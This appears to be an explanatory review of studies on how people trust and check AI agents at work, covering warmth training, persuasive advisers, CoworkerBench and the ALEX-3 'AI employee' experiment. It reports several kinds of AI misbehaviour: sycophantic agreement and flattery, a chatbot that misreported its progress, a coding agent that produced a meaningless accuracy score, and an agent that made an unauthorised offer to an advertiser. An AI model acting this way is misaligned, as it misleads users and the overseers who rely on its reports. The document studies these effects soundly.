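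The study had only 44 participants, 11 in each group, so a few unusual people could have produced any of these patterns. The task also makes it hard to call the result overreliance. Even the unreliable AI was right twice as often as the human teammate, so someone who knew nothing about a location did best by following it. People with the unreliable Pixie got more locations right than people with the unreliable plain AI. At work, the alternative to believing an agent is usually to check its source, which is much better than asking a colleague who is wrong 70% of the time.

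In the second study, about 40 people did a similar task with an AI whose messages contained face emojis in one block of rounds, icons such as flags in another, and none in a third. Emojis had no effect on trust or influence. They slightly raised ratings of the AI's performance when it was reliable, and they affected how likeable people found it.

This suggests that making an agent slightly more likeable does not necessarily make people trust it more, but the round-by-round trust ratings were too insensitive to settle the question. They did not differ significantly between the AI that was wrong 10% of the time and the one that was wrong 40% of the time, so they were unlikely to detect the effect of a smiley face. Pixie also had a name and an eager personality, so her effect, if real, may depend on a whole character rather than decoration.

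### Training a model to be warm

All these experiments changed only the assistant's manner and kept the quality of its advice the same, which assumes that a company can make an agent friendlier without making its advice worse. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested that assumption on five models: two of Meta's Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

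The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to be warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained each model further on the rewritten replies so that it learned to answer in the same style. They asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

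The warm versions made more mistakes in every subject. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, a relative increase of about 60%. The paper's abstract gives increases of "10 to 30" points, well above these averages for plain questions. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's web summary of the research, gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

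The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote.

| Message to the model | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

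People rarely tell a work agent that they are sad, but they state mistaken beliefs much more often because managers often say what they expect to find. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse a user's mistake, which matches the rise in sycophancy that steering caused in the British trial.

To test whether any extra training would damage a model, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models' answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 7.0 points. The cold rewrites may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, so some other feature of the style could still contribute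 to the warm models' errors.

Standard tests would mostly have missed the problem, so a company that chose an agent by its published scores would have had little warning. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on widely used tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The warm models seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in open conversation.

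All five models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, which could reward warmth and accuracy together. They also point out that a major provider had to withdraw a chatbot personality update because of sycophancy, so the problem isn't confined to the laboratory. Many companies would instruct a model to be friendly rather than retrain it. When the researchers did this with three models, the drops in accuracy were similar but smaller and less consistent than after retraining. The largest, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama model, came when users stated mistaken beliefs.

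### When trust and accuracy move apart

Warmth could worsen calibration in two ways, by adding errors and by making people more likely to accept them. Suppose a neutral model gets 120 of 1,000 answers wrong and its users accept 35% of the wrong answers, a rate inferred from the quiz figures for a typical participant. They would accept 42 errors. If warmth raises the number of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points, to 194, and the acceptance rate stays the same, they would accept 68. If the acceptance rate also rises to 53%, they would accept 103.

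The last figure combines two uncertain effects from different models and tasks, so it illustrates how the effects multiply but does not predict what would happen in an office. The increase from 42 to 68 has firmer support. It would occur without any change in users' feelings, as long as they trusted the warm model as much as they had trusted the neutral one, which is likely if they never see the two side by side.

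Researchers need two kinds of experiment. In the first, one group reviews a warm agent's outputs and another reviews identical outputs from a neutral agent. This design leaves out any errors that warmth causes. In the second, each agent does its own work, so those errors are included, but researchers cannot tell whether reviewers missed more errors because they liked the agent or because it made different ones.

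A company can measure how an agent's persona affects its accuracy without studying its staff. It could give the agent 200 past tasks with known answers, once with its usual persona and once with instructions to be brief and impersonal, and count the mistakes each time. Some of the tasks should contain a plausible false assumption, for example that a supplier's discount still applies, because the warm models did worst when users were wrong.

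## Advisers that are always wrong: track record and feedback

A company can test an agent on past tasks with known answers, but most reviewers judge it by the work it has done for them. If reviewers who start out too trusting learn from the agent's mistakes, its friendly manner matters less. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn about an AI adviser over repeated conversations.

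### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, then answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not the answer was true. Over the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

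After each conversation, some participants learned the correct answer and others received no feedback. All 123 students in the first experiment received feedback, and none of the 128 in the second did. In both experiments, the last question was one the student felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about it for roughly half of the students. In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. Their last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who followed the adviser gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Instead of having a conversation, some of these students saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

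The table shows how many students followed the adviser on the last question.

| Last question | Adviser's record so far | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Student unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Student unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Student sure and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
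| Student sure and correct, hint only | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Student sure and correct, hint only | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make students less likely to follow the adviser. In the third experiment, 48% of students followed the always-wrong adviser and 38% followed the always-right one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

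The students noticed at least some of the errors. In the second experiment, they resisted the always-wrong adviser more often during the first four conversations, which covered questions they felt sure of. Afterwards they correctly estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others. But noticing errors did not make them more cautious on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

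Even with feedback, students' opinions of the adviser could differ from their behaviour. In the first experiment, students rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong adviser in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% had just followed its advice, whereas about 40% would have switched by chance. A company that surveys its staff could therefore find them sceptical of an agent whose work they continue to accept.

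### What feedback teaches

Feedback also made students more likely to follow a previously reliable adviser into a wrong answer. When the adviser had always been right before, 67% of students who had received feedback followed it into a wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Their decision was reasonable, because the adviser had just corrected them on two questions they had felt sure about and might have been doing so again. The students had learned from feedback how reliable the adviser was in general, but they could not tell from this whether a particular answer was wrong. A reviewer whose trust in a good agent is well calibrated will still let some of its rare errors through.

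A good track record increased reliance on bare hints as well as on conversations, and the main analysis found no significant difference between the two effects. The experiments therefore mostly concern competence-based trust, and show that people can badly misplace it even without a relationship with the adviser or affection for it.

Feedback may not be enough, either. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel and picture questions. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases the rating did not change. People who never changed their rating were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. The others started about as far off and finished 21.1 points off.

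Biswas and colleagues warn that participants who left a rating unchanged may have changed their minds slightly, or may not have bothered to move the slider. Still, the result makes it harder to diagnose affective trust from how people respond to errors. If a reviewer's opinion of an agent doesn't change after several known mistakes, the reason could be affection or ordinary inertia.

### AI advisers, human advisers and flattery

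In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 263 adults recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, with feedback after every answer. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. A good record also increased agreement much more for the AI than for the human. On the last question, 90% followed an AI that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

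This is weak evidence that people trust AI more than colleagues. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend a randomly chosen answer, which contradicted their own about half the time. They wrote messages a quarter as long as the AI's, and some defended true answers with invented facts. An accountant explaining a tax rule to a colleague would do better. The experiment also didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly.

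People already relied more on the AI in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with them, 83% followed the AI and 50% followed the human. Reliance on the AI started high and had little room to grow, so the main effect of experience was to lower it when the AI proved unreliable. With a new AI colleague, the danger may be less that trust builds up over months than that it starts high and people never see the evidence that would lower it.

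Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with successful persuasion in more than 3,500 conversations. Flattery had the strongest link. When the AI flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high. This fits the quiz in which a warm tone made people accept more wrong answers, but Jones and colleagues did not vary flattery at random, and an AI may flatter people who already seem inclined to agree. Flattery was also not essential, since GPT-5 was still highly persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

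### Why months together may teach little

At work, feedback is rarely as prompt or as clear as it was in these experiments. People often ask an AI about things they don't know, which makes its mistakes hard for them to spot. A flawed sales forecast may take two quarters to show, by which time the market has changed and nobody can tell whether the agent was at fault. Some errors never surface, such as leaving a good job applicant off a shortlist. A team can therefore work with an agent for a year and still be in much the same position as the students who received no feedback.

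Reviewers also get much of their feedback from checking, so they get less of it as they check less. Suppose an agent gets 10 of every 100 outputs wrong, and its reviewer notices 70% of the errors in the outputs they open. If the reviewer opens 60 outputs, they find about four errors. Encouraged, they open only 20 of the next 100 and find one or two. The agent seems to have improved, although it is making as many mistakes as before. Dividing the errors found by the outputs opened would give about 7% both times, but the reviewer would have to keep a tally of both.

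The experiments may exaggerate the problem in some respects. The five conversations took place in one session, and in the first experiment each lasted little more than a minute. Participants had no money at stake, whereas an accountant who approves a wrong invoice may have to explain it. Over hundreds of tasks, people may also notice clues that five conversations can't provide, such as an agent contradicting its own report from last week.

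### Why a few successes mislead

Even a reviewer who learns of every error can draw the wrong conclusion from a short run of good work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a job in a simulated organisation for one working day, with other AI models playing the colleagues. The 100 tasks, such as updating a schedule, covered 60 occupations and were technically easy. The hard part was knowing what the agent had no authority to decide, promise or reveal.

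Each agent attempted every task three times. The best one, Astra 6.2, succeeded at least once on 84% of tasks but all three times on only 50%. Its success rate on a single attempt was 68%. These figures imply that after succeeding once on a task, the agent would fail about one in six repeats of it, and after two successes in a row, about one in eight.

In one task, the agent was a television programming director whose local show had lost its slot to a network broadcast. It did everything correctly in one of three attempts. In the other two, it rebuilt the schedule and informed everyone, but also offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved. A manager who saw only the successful attempt would know that the agent could do the job, but not how reliably.

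Success on one part of a job is also a poor guide to success on another. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but 61.3% of those on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. In 79% of the cases where the three strongest set-ups failed a task that tested both technical and organisational skills, they had passed every technical check. Someone reviewing the finished schedule would see nothing wrong, because the unapproved promise would be in a customer email that the reviewer may never open.

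These failure rates probably overstate how often agents fail in ordinary offices, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four AI models had failed during development. Professionals who did some of the same simulated jobs were no better at discretion than the average agent, but they had to learn about an unfamiliar company while the clock ran at eight times normal speed. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is more useful to a manager deciding how much to check.

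A longer record helps, but less than people might expect. If someone has carefully checked forty weekly reports and found no mistakes, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If nobody checked the reports, the record is evidence only that nobody complained.

A second AI can supply the missing feedback only if someone writes down what the agent must not do. Barres and colleagues asked five models to judge from records of completed workdays whether the agent had handled them well, without showing them the specific checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed workdays. The models read the two failed attempts at the television task 30 times in total and approved them every time, often describing the unauthorised offer and calling it correct.

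### Trust after visible errors

When people do see an agent fail, they might lose less trust in it if it has a human-like character. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust lasted longer when the adviser was more human-like, especially under greater uncertainty. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared. How an agent responds to its own mistakes may therefore affect trust as much as its face or name does.

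A later replication was less supportive. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advisers' accuracy fell in stages from 100% to zero. Trust in the advisers fell at different rates, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resistant to the decline. Each participant worked with all four advisers, which should have made a protective effect easier to detect.

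*More Human-Likeness, More Trust?* (2019) offers one way to reconcile such results. Its participants said they trusted human-like agents more, but they followed advice based only on its quality. A character may change what people say about an agent more than how they use its output. In a very small study, errors also seemed to reduce the influence of the friendly AI teammate Pixie less than that of a plain one. None of these experiments tested a character that people had worked with for months.

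Apologies seem to improve people's feelings more than they restore beliefs about competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot made mistakes on construction-style tasks and then apologised expressively. People felt better about the interaction, but the apology only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. The share willing to let it try again was 90% after one failure and 63% after two. Partial recovery is better for oversight than full recovery, because an apology is no evidence that the robot will do better next time.

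Apologies, explanations and promises also become less effective at repairing trust as errors accumulate, according to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), and a broken promise reduces trust in a robot more than a simpler attempt at repair does. In experiments described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), none of four repair strategies fully restored trust after several failures. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories, says that even one major failure can permanently destroy trust in a machine.

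This seems to conflict with the finding that students kept following an adviser that was always wrong, but the students without feedback never learned that it was wrong. People lose trust in machines over the errors they see. A team may therefore abandon a good agent after one embarrassing mistake in a client meeting, but keep a worse agent whose mistakes are hidden in spreadsheets.

### Users who keep going after a failure

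Some people notice an AI's serious errors and keep using it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Many described a surge of appreciation early on, and later failures did little to change how they valued the AI. Rhonda, a business owner, relied on a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and continued to use the chatbot.

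Beacock and colleagues argue that people keep using AI because it makes them feel more capable, and that they weigh this benefit against the harm from errors. They do not attribute the continued use to emotional trust. Sal, a medical student, said his trust couldn't be broken because "I never had it in the first place". But affection is hard to rule out for some users. One woman called her chatbot her "big sister", and a musician said the AI seemed "invested in my growth".

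The study can't show how many people forgive errors, because it recruited people who used AI every day and so left out anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. Continued use also doesn't imply overreliance, since Rhonda could sensibly keep using her chatbot and check every slide. The interviews took place in 2025, mostly with users of ordinary chatbots, whose mistakes appear on screen in front of the person who asked. People have fewer chances to notice mistakes made by an agent that works overnight.

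*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied the quality of work people produce with an AI agent. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave, using an AI coding agent. The data did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent would invent a substitute for this missing outcome from some of the data and then predict it from the same data, so the resulting accuracy score, often above 90%, was meaningless. Eleven of the 15 participants who trained a model submitted one with this kind of flaw.

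Before starting, participants rated their trust in AI for data work and their comfort with delegating to it. Those with more trust were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged and more satisfied, but their work was not significantly more complete or valid. With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a moderate link with quality, and its measure of trust does not separate affection from belief in the agent's competence. Still, the results suggest that a manager who asks reviewers how confident they are may mainly learn how much they trusted the agent beforehand. The agent's impressive accuracy score also looked like feedback, so a reviewer who relied on it would have gained confidence for a bad reason.

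### Different causes, different remedies

A reviewer may approve an agent's invoices without checking them because the agent has formatted forty reports perfectly, or because the reviewer is fond of it. Either way, the company ends up with the same unchecked errors. In the first case, the reviewer has extended competence-based trust from easy work to harder work, and lacks information about how well the agent does the harder work. The company can record the agent's errors separately for each type of task and show reviewers the figures. When a mistake surfaces months later, someone should tell the person who approved the work so that they can learn from it. The company can also add a few outputs with known errors to the queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, which gives them the prompt feedback that ordinary work lacks.

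Better information may do little for a reviewer who already knows the error rate and still doesn't want to find fault with the agent. It makes more sense to weaken the influence of the relationship, for example by removing the agent's name and chatty remarks from work before review, or by having someone who doesn't work with the agent decide whether to send it back. These measures would not help with overextended competence-based trust, because a reviewer impressed by forty tidy reports would be just as impressed if a curt, nameless agent had written them.

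To find out which problem it has, a company could show reviewers the agent's error rate on invoices and see whether they open more invoices. If they don't, the cause could be affection or habit. The company could then remove the agent's name and friendly wording from a random half of the invoices and plant errors in both halves. If reviewers catch more of the planted errors in the half without the name and friendly wording, the persona is part of the problem.

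## ALEX-3: managers reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

A name and a job title might make people check an agent's work less carefully, even if the agent has no friendly manner. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* by giving managers flawed documents to review. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the drafts, and others that ALEX-3, an "AI employee" on their team, had produced them. Emma Wiles is a business professor at Boston University. The co-authors, Megan Hsu, Julie Bedard and Matthew Kropp, work at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group.

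ALEX-3 had no personality, and no manager exchanged messages with it. The experiment therefore tests the "AI employee" framing on its own, without warmth or rapport. If the framing alone weakens checking, a company could easily blame the problem on a friendly persona instead.

### Companies that list AI agents as staff

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, most of them in the United States. All worked in the private sector and regularly reviewed documents, and two-thirds were directors, vice-presidents or executives. Thirty-one percent said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisation chart or a "work chart", which shows human and AI workers together. A senior executive at a logistics company described an agent that had a job description and performance targets as "technically an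 equivalent peer on your team".

Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with an invented agent, Heath Ledger, which handles a finance department's incoming invoices. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, writes a short memo on any discrepancies and recommends whether to pay. It can schedule routine invoices for payment by itself, but a human manager has to sign off before any money leaves the company, so the last safeguard depends on how carefully that manager reads the memo.

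Among companies with agents on their org charts, 31% employ more than 10,000 people, compared with 17% of other companies. Their managers are more junior, more likely to have a boss who encourages them to use AI, and more likely to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%). About three-quarters of these managers said that their leaders still describe AI as a tool, and half said that leaders describe it as a teammate.

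### Five documents and three descriptions of their author

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Each had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents with deliberate errors, flagging and commenting on anything that looked wrong. The managers were split into three groups, and within each field only the introduction to the documents differed between groups.

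| Detail in the introduction | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Who drafted the documents | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Time together | "Recently started using" it | Six months | Six months |
| Place in the company | None | Direct report, on the organisation chart | Direct report, on the organisation chart |
| Background | Generative AI | Generative AI | Recent hire from a similar job elsewhere |

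The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of the real errors that a manager flags. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that point to real errors. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and the score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them rightly. Precision is 70%, recall is 35% and F1 is 0.47. Someone who flagged every line would catch every error but still get a poor score, because most of the flags would be false alarms.

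Managers then decided whether to ask for another person to review the documents. Nearly everyone did when asking had no effect on their reward, so the researchers also offered a version in which managers who asked for a review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leaders and the AI system.

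### No effect on the average manager

Across all 813 managers, calling the AI an employee made no detectable difference to checking. The average F1 score was 0.48 with the tool framing and 0.003 lower with the AI employee framing. The margin of error is about 0.04 in either direction, so a large average effect is unlikely. Requests for further review, when they carried a cost, rose by 2 percentage points from 46%, which could easily be chance. Managers assigned themselves 1.5 points less responsibility and the AI 3 points more, but neither change was statistically significant.

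Some managers had missed the description of who or what drafted the documents. Afterwards, about a quarter of the tool group could not correctly identify the drafter, compared with about one in ten of the AI employee group. This would have made any difference between the two groups harder to detect, though it probably would not have hidden a large one.

Several news reports left out the null result. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, wrote that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee, and BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) gives the same figure. Neither limits the figure to a subgroup, but in the March 2026 draft the share of errors caught fell by only 0.3 percentage points across the whole sample.

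### Managers who already had AI agents on the chart

The effects appeared among managers whose companies list AI agents on their org charts. The table shows this subgroup's results with the tool framing and how they changed when the author was ALEX-3 or Alex.

| Outcome | AI tool | Change with AI employee | Change with human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Recall | 37% | −7 points | +5 points |
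| Precision | 70% | −8 points | +2 points |
| Asked for further review at a cost | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the manager | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | −20 points |

The fall in F1 is about 16% of the starting score. The April abstract for MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) gives the same percentage. So does the July version of the paper, newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The 18% in other reports may refer to recall, which fell 7 points from 37%, a drop of close to a fifth.

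Precision probably fell as well, although that estimate is less certain. Lenient reviewers would probably flag only the clear mistakes in ALEX-3's work, which should have raised precision. Lower precision and lower recall together look more like inattention than leniency.

Managers who believed they were reviewing a human's work did not show these effects. In this subgroup, they caught slightly more errors, asked for fewer extra reviews and took more responsibility themselves, although all of these estimates are imprecise. Describing the author as an employee therefore weakens checking only if the author is also an AI.

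### How solid the subgroup result is

If the 23% share from the survey also holds for the 813, the subgroup contains about 190 managers, or roughly 60 in each group. The reported standard errors imply that the true fall in F1 could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.13. They also imply that the difference between these managers and the rest has a p-value of about 0.03 for F1 and about 0.004 for requests for further review. Only the result for requests would survive a simple correction for testing five outcomes. The best-supported finding is that managers asked for more help with ALEX-3's work, but the headlines were about missed errors.

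The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't show whether the researchers planned to look at this subgroup. It describes how they would assign managers to groups and lists five kinds of outcome, including error detection and requests for review, but it doesn't mention organisation charts or the division of responsibility. Both may be in the full analysis plan, which is not public. The researchers asked about charts in a survey before the experiment began, so the framing can't have influenced the answers. But they aimed for about 260 managers per group, a number suited to measuring average effects, which were null.

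Managers in the subgroup were randomly assigned to read about either ALEX-3 or a tool, so that comparison is a proper experiment. The comparison between companies with and without agents on their charts is not randomized. Wiles and colleagues think the label works only where it is believable, because a manager whose company has never employed an AI reads "AI employee" as empty talk. Companies with agents on their charts may instead attract or produce a different kind of manager. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or company size produced the same pattern, and none did. They did not report the same check for seniority, although 43% of the managers at companies with agents on the chart were below director level, compared with 30% elsewhere. Junior managers may be more used to sending work to others for approval.

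The descriptions of the author also differ in more than the label. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, while the manager had only "recently" started using the tool. Six months in a job suggests that somebody has found the work acceptable, which is a reason to trust ALEX-3's competence. Length of service can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had been there just as long and managers didn't check that work any less. But Alex was also introduced as a recent hire from another company, and managers tend to look closely at a newcomer's work.

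The bigger difference is who wrote the drafts. In the tool group, the manager had produced them with software, while in the AI employee group, the manager only reviewed drafts that ALEX-3 had produced. People may read their own drafts more carefully than someone else's, whatever the software is called. To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers would need to tell both groups that ALEX-3 had worked with the department for six months and drafted the documents alone, and vary only whether they called it a tool or an employee.

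At work, these details usually come together, since an agent that starts jobs unprompted produces drafts that no manager wrote. The experiment is a reasonable guide to what happens when a company adopts the whole arrangement, but a poor one to whether taking the agent off the org chart would help if managers still reviewed work that an agent had done alone.

### Whether the extra reviews make up for the missed errors

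With ALEX-3, managers were more likely to call in another reviewer, although reluctance to expose a colleague's mistakes should make people less likely to do so. Calling in a second reviewer isn't quite the same as reporting an error, and it can be a way to avoid an awkward job. But it opens the agent's work to more scrutiny, which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that people protect an AI colleague by keeping quiet.

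Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, quotes Kropp describing the requests for help as "passing the buck" and creating more work for others. But asking for help was often the right decision. Wiles and colleagues counted a manager's choice as correct if the manager had caught fewer than half of the errors and asked for help, or had caught more and didn't ask. In the subgroup, the AI employee framing raised the share who chose correctly by about 17 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement. The average manager caught only about 40% of the errors, so almost anything that made managers ask more often would have raised the share.

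The experiment had no second reviewer, but a rough calculation shows how many more errors one could catch. Suppose the documents contain 100 errors and the second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the first one missed. Suppose also that requests for help don't depend on how many errors the first reviewer missed.

| | First reviewer catches | Chance of a second review | Second reviewer adds | Total caught |
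|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 37 | 50% | 12 | 49 |
| AI employee | 30 | 72% | 19 | 49 |
| AI employee, if the second reviewer is also less careful | 30 | 72% | 15 | 45 |

The extra reviews could make up for nearly all of the missed errors, but they would add 22 reviews for every 100 first reviews. They would make up for fewer errors if the second reviewer also thinks of the drafts as ALEX-3's responsibility or assumes that the first manager read them properly, and for none if nobody has time for a second review. A company that tells its managers to stop passing work on, without getting them to read it more carefully, could therefore end up with more errors than before.

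### Responsibility as a rival to affection

Wiles and colleagues attribute their results to accountability. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool treats the tool like a spreadsheet and expects to answer for any mistake. They cite research by Lerner and Tetlock indicating that people examine evidence more carefully when they expect others to judge their decisions. When an employee has written the budget, the manager feels like a supervisor, and mistakes seem to be the author's responsibility. This is partly reasonable when the author is human, because a company can retrain, discipline or dismiss a person. It can't do any of these to ALEX-3 in the ordinary sense, so responsibility shifts to something that can't bear it. The researchers call this gap an "accountability wedge".

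For example, when asked whose fault a mistake by the AI would be, one manager they interviewed replied that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Another, whose company has an agent named Kevin, said people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made a mistake, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*.

Affective trust would also lead managers to miss errors, but because they felt comfortable depending on the agent. The experiment gives little sign of that. The AI employee framing did not make managers more confident about signing off the documents, or significantly more willing to let such an assistant make decisions without a human. By contrast, they were 23 percentage points more willing to give that authority to the human employee than to the tool. "It's not that they necessarily think it's so good," Wiles told HCAMag. "They're just sort of like, it's already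 not my job."

The framing raised the share of people who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58%. Among managers at companies without agents on the org chart, the share rose by 9 points and error detection did not fall. However, being comfortable with the idea of an AI subordinate is very different from being fond of a particular one.

The evidence for accountability is not strong either. Managers in the subgroup shifted more responsibility away from themselves and towards the AI than other managers did, but these differences have p-values of about 0.06 and 0.08. Managers assigned responsibility only after the review, so those who knew they had done it badly had a reason to blame ALEX-3. The results by company size also fit the theory poorly. At companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI employee framing moved nearly 6 points of responsibility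 away from managers and a similar amount to the AI, yet managers caught as many errors as before and asked for no more reviews. A modest shift in responsibility doesn't seem enough to weaken checking.

The shift was also only partial. Managers in the subgroup still held themselves about 42% responsible for ALEX-3's documents, and the AI about 27%. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns of the reverse problem, in which pairing an employee with AI makes the employee seem mainly responsible, including for errors that come largely from the system. Within the same company, a reviewer may feel that a mistake was Kevin's while everyone else blames the reviewer.

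Competence-based trust could also contribute. HCAMag reports that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee. A reviewer who thinks this way is relying on the employer's judgement, without evidence about the agent's work. Wiles and colleagues did not report how competent managers thought ALEX-3 was, so they can't separate the effect of this trust from that of a loss of responsibility.

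The results also do not completely rule out affection. A manager whose company has a popular AI agent might transfer some goodwill to ALEX-3, and only managers at companies with agents on the org chart would be likely to do so. To separate the explanations, researchers could independently vary whether the same agent is described as a tool or an employee and whether it is curt or friendly, then see whether the label or the friendliness weakens checking.

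The distinction matters for any agent already in use that has both a persona and a place in the team, such as the friendly one in more than twenty Google teams. If a company removes both the agent's name and its friendly wording, and reviewers then catch more errors, the company won't know which change helped. Removing only the friendly wording would be a better test of warmth.

### Reports that trust fell

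According to Rogelberg, managers who reviewed the AI employee's work reported 10% lower trust in how their workplace would use AI and 7% more concern about losing their jobs to it. Krass also lists eroded trust among the experiment's results. If that were right, calling an AI an employee would make people both trust less and check less, which would be strange.

The March draft suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the press figures most likely come from the earlier survey, or a later analysis of it, and not from the experiment. In the experiment, about 21% of managers were worried about job security with the tool framing, and the AI employee framing lowered this by less than one percentage point. The draft reports no experimental result on trust. In the survey, managers were asked whether "the way my company talks about AI reduces my trust" in how the organisation will use it. They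 agreed more, and worried more about their jobs, when their leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee. BCG also links a similar figure to how leaders framed AI, saying that managers were 13% more likely to feel unsure of their professional identity when leaders framed AI as people.

These are correlations between what companies say and how their managers feel. Companies that call AI an employee may also be planning to cut staff, and managers could be reacting to those plans rather than to the label. The statement is also about trust in the employer. A manager can distrust the company's intentions and still approve everything ALEX-3 writes, so the figure is not evidence for or against affective trust in an agent.

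The experiment counts against one reason for giving agents names and job titles. Kropp told Rogelberg that managers hoped this would help staff accept the technology, but managers who read about ALEX-3 were no more eager to adopt AI than the others. About 90% of them already wanted to, which left little room for an increase.

### A named human for each agent

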